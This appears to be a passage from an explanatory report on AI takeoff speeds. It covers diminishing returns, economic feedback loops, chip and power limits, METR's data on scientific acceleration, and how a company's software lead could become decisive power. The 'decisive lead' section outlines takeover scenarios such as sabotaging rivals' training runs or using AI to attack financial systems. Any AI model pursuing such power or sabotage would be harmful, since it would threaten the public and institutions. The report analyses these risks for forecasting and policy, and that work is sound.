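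Ideas may also stay hard to find after AGI. Extra chips raise the starting speed but don't raise r. In the earlier example with an r of 0.7, ten doublings of efficiency took 13.4 years. If research had started 14 times as fast, those doublings would have taken less than a year, but the next ten would have taken nearly 19 years. A delay could therefore shorten the takeoff if decisive capability required a thousandfold gain in efficiency but not if it required a millionfold gain.

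Computing power also has to build up during the delay. If slow progress puts off investors, or if companies run short of electricity or chip factories, AGI could arrive late without a large stock of unused computing power. Extra chips also wouldn't help much if the main delay after AGI were the time that experiments or training runs take.

In both models, an early AGI also usually goes with a fast takeoff, which seems to contradict Kokotajlo's argument. When Davidson reduced the median compute needed for AGI from about 10^36 to 10^31 calculations, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, and the median time from 20 to 100 per cent automation fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years. If AGI needs less compute, training runs don't have to grow as much to reach it, and companies can achieve much of that growth by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one run. Similarly, in the AI Futures Project's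 model, the same causes can make automation fast both before and after AGI.

Davidson's trade-off appears only when the compute needed for AGI stays the same and something else changes. If we learn that AGI will be late, but not why, we have some reason to expect AI research to be hard in general and the takeoff to be slow. We have more reason to expect a short takeoff if the delay came from human researchers spending years looking for one missing method while their companies kept buying chips. Kokotajlo isn't sure which effect is stronger.

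The table below shows the likely effect of each kind of diminishing return, all else equal. "Final size" means how much AI improves with a given stock of chips before progress becomes negligible.

| Kind of diminishing return | Date of AGI | Length of takeoff | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find at every stage | Later | Longer | Smaller |
| Ideas are hard to find only before AGI | Later | Shorter if chips accumulate during the delay | About the same |
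| More researchers duplicate each other's work | Slightly later | Longer, mainly because research speeds up less at the start | Smaller if r falls below one |
| Experiments run short of computing power | Later | Longer, and dependent on the supply of chips | Smaller |
| Capability rises slowly with effective compute | Later | Longer | Smaller gain in capability |
| A few research tasks resist automation | Later | Possibly shorter from AGI, but longer from the first automated research | About the same |
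| Software has a low ceiling | Little change unless the ceiling is near | Slightly longer, or endless if the ceiling is below decisive capability | Smaller |

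## From faster AI progress to faster science and decisive power

An AI could become superhuman at improving its own software without being able to run a factory, test a drug or defeat a rival government. Even if takeoff in AI research is fast, its effects on other sciences, the economy and the balance of power may therefore take much longer.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues show that the narrow capabilities AI uses to improve algorithms can advance faster and faster while the broad capabilities that raise output in the wider economy advance more and more slowly. This happens if each further gain in algorithmic efficiency improves the broad capabilities less. Such a split seems plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, whereas practical work may depend on data that nobody has collected.

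For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the sum of the loop's total elasticity and a second term must exceed one. The second term is the percentage change in how strongly broad capabilities respond to efficiency when efficiency rises by one per cent. If the total elasticity is 1.2 and the second term is −0.3, the sum is 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate then rises by about 15 per cent, but the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7 per cent.

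Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division is a simplification. Coding and much of mathematics are easy to check and also useful outside AI research, so a narrow acceleration would still affect the economy, though very unevenly. They can imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and helping find new materials while messier fields advance slowly.

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. AI models were much weaker for much of the past three years, so these answers are a poor guide to what current models could do.

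### The loop through money and machines

An AI company can also spend its revenue on more chips and data for the next model. According to Todd, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total rather than from faster growth at either company. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies still get most of the money they spend from investors, so their budgets depend heavily on what investors expect.

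Part of this loop can continue even if researchers have run out of ideas for improving algorithms. The revenue from a better model can pay for a larger training run, which produces a still better model.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether progress sustains itself by adding up the strength of the software loop, the effect of revenue on training compute and data, and the effect of revenue on research compute. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.4, so it would fade by itself. If ten times the training compute triples revenue, and spending on chips rises in proportion to revenue, the loop through training compute adds 0.48. The loop through research compute adds another 0.32 if r is 1, compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, and better algorithms raise revenue as much as extra training compute does. The total is 1.2, so progress accelerates. If ten times the training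 compute raised revenue by only 50%, the total would be about 0.7 and progress would fade.

Researchers have little direct evidence on how revenue responds to capability. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop.

### Spillovers between fields

In their study of economic and technological loops, Davidson and colleagues treat research as a network in which progress and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Both also raise output, some of which pays for more research.

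Fields that speed each other up can accelerate together even if none of them could alone. Suppose a one per cent improvement in software makes software improve 0.7 per cent faster and hardware 0.4 per cent faster, and a one per cent improvement in hardware makes hardware improve 0.7 per cent faster and software 0.4 per cent faster. Progress in either field alone would slow down, because 0.7 is less than one. But when both improve by one per cent, each then improves 1.1 per cent faster, so both accelerate. If the spillovers were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the sum would be 0.9 and both would slow down.

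Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research but only five per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth still becomes infinite within six years, so these equations too must stop applying before then. But the simulation suggests that an acceleration could spread well beyond software before AI can do most other work. Davidson and colleagues find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

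In a review of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek give more weight to production than to research. If machines could do all production work, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also argues that feedback loops outside algorithms could transform the world without superintelligence. It expects these loops to take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for a loop in algorithms.

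### Limits on chips, power and spending

Spending on AI can't outgrow the economy for long, a problem Cunningham and colleagues describe as running "out of GDP". If spending starts at one per cent of GDP and triples every year while GDP grows by two per cent, it exceeds GDP in a little over four years. Its growth would have to slow well before then, unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

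Companies may slow down earlier because they have to order chips before they know how much they will earn. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei explaining that Anthropic can't buy a trillion dollars of computing a year in 2027 because it would go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold growth and revenue grew only fivefold. Technologik adds that companies must earn back the cost of training by getting customers to use their models, which means dealing with regulators, lawsuits and old computer systems.

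New data centres also need chips, electricity and permission to build. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion.

AI might find ways around some of these obstacles. Technologik compares this to the Indian drug industry, which invented much cheaper manufacturing processes in the 1990s, but notes that this took years of trials and regulatory work. These limits mainly affect the feedback loop that runs through money and machines. They would do little to stop software progress from accelerating on chips that a company already owned, but they could delay its effects on everything else.

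### Weak links in the wider economy

Charles Jones, whose 1995 growth model underlies most models of self-improvement, applies the weakest-link argument to the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that computers calculate very fast, but people still have to decide what to calculate. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the person using it is not 100 million times as productive.

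Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, summarises the historical case. US income per person has grown by about two per cent a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not lastingly raise that rate.

Software accounts for about two per cent of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software would raise GDP by only about two per cent. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 per cent. At the same elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour would double GDP. The 19 per cent figure therefore implies either that other inputs are harder to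 replace or that AI increases the supply of cognitive labour only to a limited extent.

Jones nevertheless thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate. He expects this to happen only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which would delay the largest gains.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation has therefore raised growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's figures include output only four per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

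In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than in the scenarios Jones considers. Growth of 13 per cent would double output about every six years, so even the more cautious side includes a scenario far outside historical experience.

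National averages can also hide sudden changes. In Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines to argue that a technology typically spreads once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. It then raises productivity very quickly but briefly in one part of the economy. Steadily improving AI could cause many such bursts in different industries without explosive GDP growth.

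### Whether discoveries have sped up

In August 2026, METR looked for signs that AI had sped up discovery outside the leading companies. Its note *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines public records in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and uses January 2026 as the point when AI's effect might have become visible. Reports of security flaws have risen sharply and mathematics has probably sped up, but METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms.

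The table shows some of the largest increases, with part-year counts converted to yearly rates. cURL and OpenSSL are widely used programs for transferring and encrypting data.

| What METR counted | 2025 | 2026 | Rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times |
| Security flaws in Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
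| Security flaws in Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |
| New papers in combinatorics | 368 a month | 743 in July | 2 times |

The records link AI to 42 per cent of the 2026 flaws in cURL but only 1.3 per cent of those in Microsoft products. Some people may have used AI without saying so, but companies may also have spent more on finding flaws, with or without AI. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. The number of the most serious flaws has generally increased less than the number of minor ones. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws rose by 45 per cent, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10 per cent. The gap may narrow, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it becomes public.

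METR's results for algorithms are the most relevant to self-improvement. The chess engine Stockfish has gained an average of about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning and scheduling problems, became 13 per cent faster in 2022 but only 0.6 per cent faster in 2025. AI has set a record in training a small image-recognition system, but METR doesn't consider the gain unusually large. One would expect a narrow acceleration to appear early in problems like these, because they are easy to check.

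METR calls this result a puzzle. One possible explanation is that AI companies keep their best discoveries secret. They have disclosed a few. In 2025, Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system had made an important operation in its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by one per cent. Anthropic also limits how much its public model, Claude Fable 5, helps with building frontier models. Another possible explanation is that AI is worse at this kind of discovery than at finding security flaws. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

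### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics depends mostly on thought, so a large supply of AI labour should affect it early. By August 2026, AI had helped to solve all or part of three problems from well-known lists. Claude Fable helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was on a 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century. AI also helped to solve one problem and half of another from a list of 100 that the mathematician Ben Green maintains. Mathematicians solved just under two of Green's problems a year between 2019 and 2025. METR considers the AI results weak evidence of an acceleration because there are so few of them. It made this assessment before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

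Paul Erdős left many more problems, and solutions seem to have become more frequent in 2024 and again in 2026, but the dates are unreliable and METR can't explain the first increase. METR also quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who expected AI to settle about 99 per cent of current questions by the end of 2026, with people understanding few of the answers. If he were even partly right, understanding and using the proofs could become the new bottleneck.

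The number of papers is a poor measure of discovery, since AI can also help people write papers with little in them. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that papers in an online archive had no more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that errors in mathematical theorems had not become rarer since 2022. Each researcher was producing more papers, but mostly because they worked in larger teams. Brand published in June, before some of the increase in METR's data.

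A drug developer, by contrast, has to test its ideas on cells, animals and people, which would take years even if AI found promising drugs instantly. AI could also help by predicting which drugs are most likely to work. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, and better predictions raised this to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many working drugs. Even perfect predictions could raise the number only tenfold, and each drug would still take as long to test unless AI also found a way to shorten trials.

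In a hypothetical scenario in Technologik, a person tells an AI to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. AI agents hire other agents to build a data centre, mine the metals for it and build a fusion reactor to power the mines. They could do 99.9 per cent of the work without waiting for any human customer, but they would still have to deal with biology, legal procedures and people's judgements about acceptable risk.

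Conversable Economist suggests that AI might speed up work on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and that gains in health could matter more to people than extra economic growth. This is still a hope. METR's note has no data on medicine, and it points out that peers usually judge the work of chemists and biologists on its quality, which no single number captures. The record of drug companies also suggests that a large increase in research doesn't guarantee more treatments.

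### How a lead could become decisive

A company with better software could gain a large advantage over its rivals before it had transformed medicine or industry. If it owned a tenth of the world's AI chips, it would need software nine times as efficient as its rivals' to run as much AI as everyone else combined. That is a little over three doublings. If efficiency doubles every nine months, the company has to be almost two and a half years ahead. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the first doubling takes 11 days, and at that pace a lead of five weeks would be enough.

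Having as much AI labour as everyone else is not enough for decisive capability, since the others would still have armies, factories and legal authority. But weak links could make these easier to disrupt than to replace. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its risks sooner, because breaking one link in a chain can do a lot of damage. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if that AI could not run either. METR's data on security flaws support the part of this argument that AI can help find weaknesses quickly. However, METR counted reported flaws, which the software's owners have a chance to fix.

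A lead could also become decisive through politics. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid technological change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions that had not yet adapted.

However, physical bottlenecks may give others time to catch up. If software has a ceiling, a rival following the same path six months behind will reach it six months after the leader. The leader's gain in the meantime depends on how fast it can build things. A six-month head start makes its industry only 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise be if that industry doubles every year, but 64 times as large if it doubles every month. The leader may also need other companies' chips and electricity, and a government could cut off either. Rivals can also learn from the leader's models, which helps them advance faster than the leader did.

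This is less reassuring if the leader can stop its rivals within those six months, for example by sabotaging their training runs or persuading a government to shut them down. A distant ceiling also makes it less reassuring, because the leader's advantage would keep growing while progress accelerated. Physical bottlenecks protect others only if the leader needs something that takes longer to build than its lead lasts. No one has shown whether a company could prevail over everyone else with software alone.

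### If progress stays steady

Smith doubts that so much should depend on whether there is an intelligence explosion. He points out that no one counts AI's rapid progress in mathematics as an explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within relatively few years even at the present steady pace.

He also argues that slowing AI down could not prevent an explosion if one is possible. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe governments and companies could achieve one. He doesn't expect AI safety research to keep up with an explosion either. Technologik is more hopeful about this, because automated research could also speed up work on monitoring and controlling AI.

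Smith's argument is stronger on how capable AI will become than on who will control it. If every company improves by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company with a six-month lead stays seven points ahead. Several companies and governments would then reach each dangerous capability within months of one another. In an intelligence explosion, the same lead could become decisive. A delay of two to five years, which Smith considers small, could also be long enough to pass laws or build defences.

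Smith thinks slowing AI down might help safety research catch up if progress is steady, but would achieve little if progress is explosive. Governments deciding whether to slow AI down would therefore still need to judge which is more likely.
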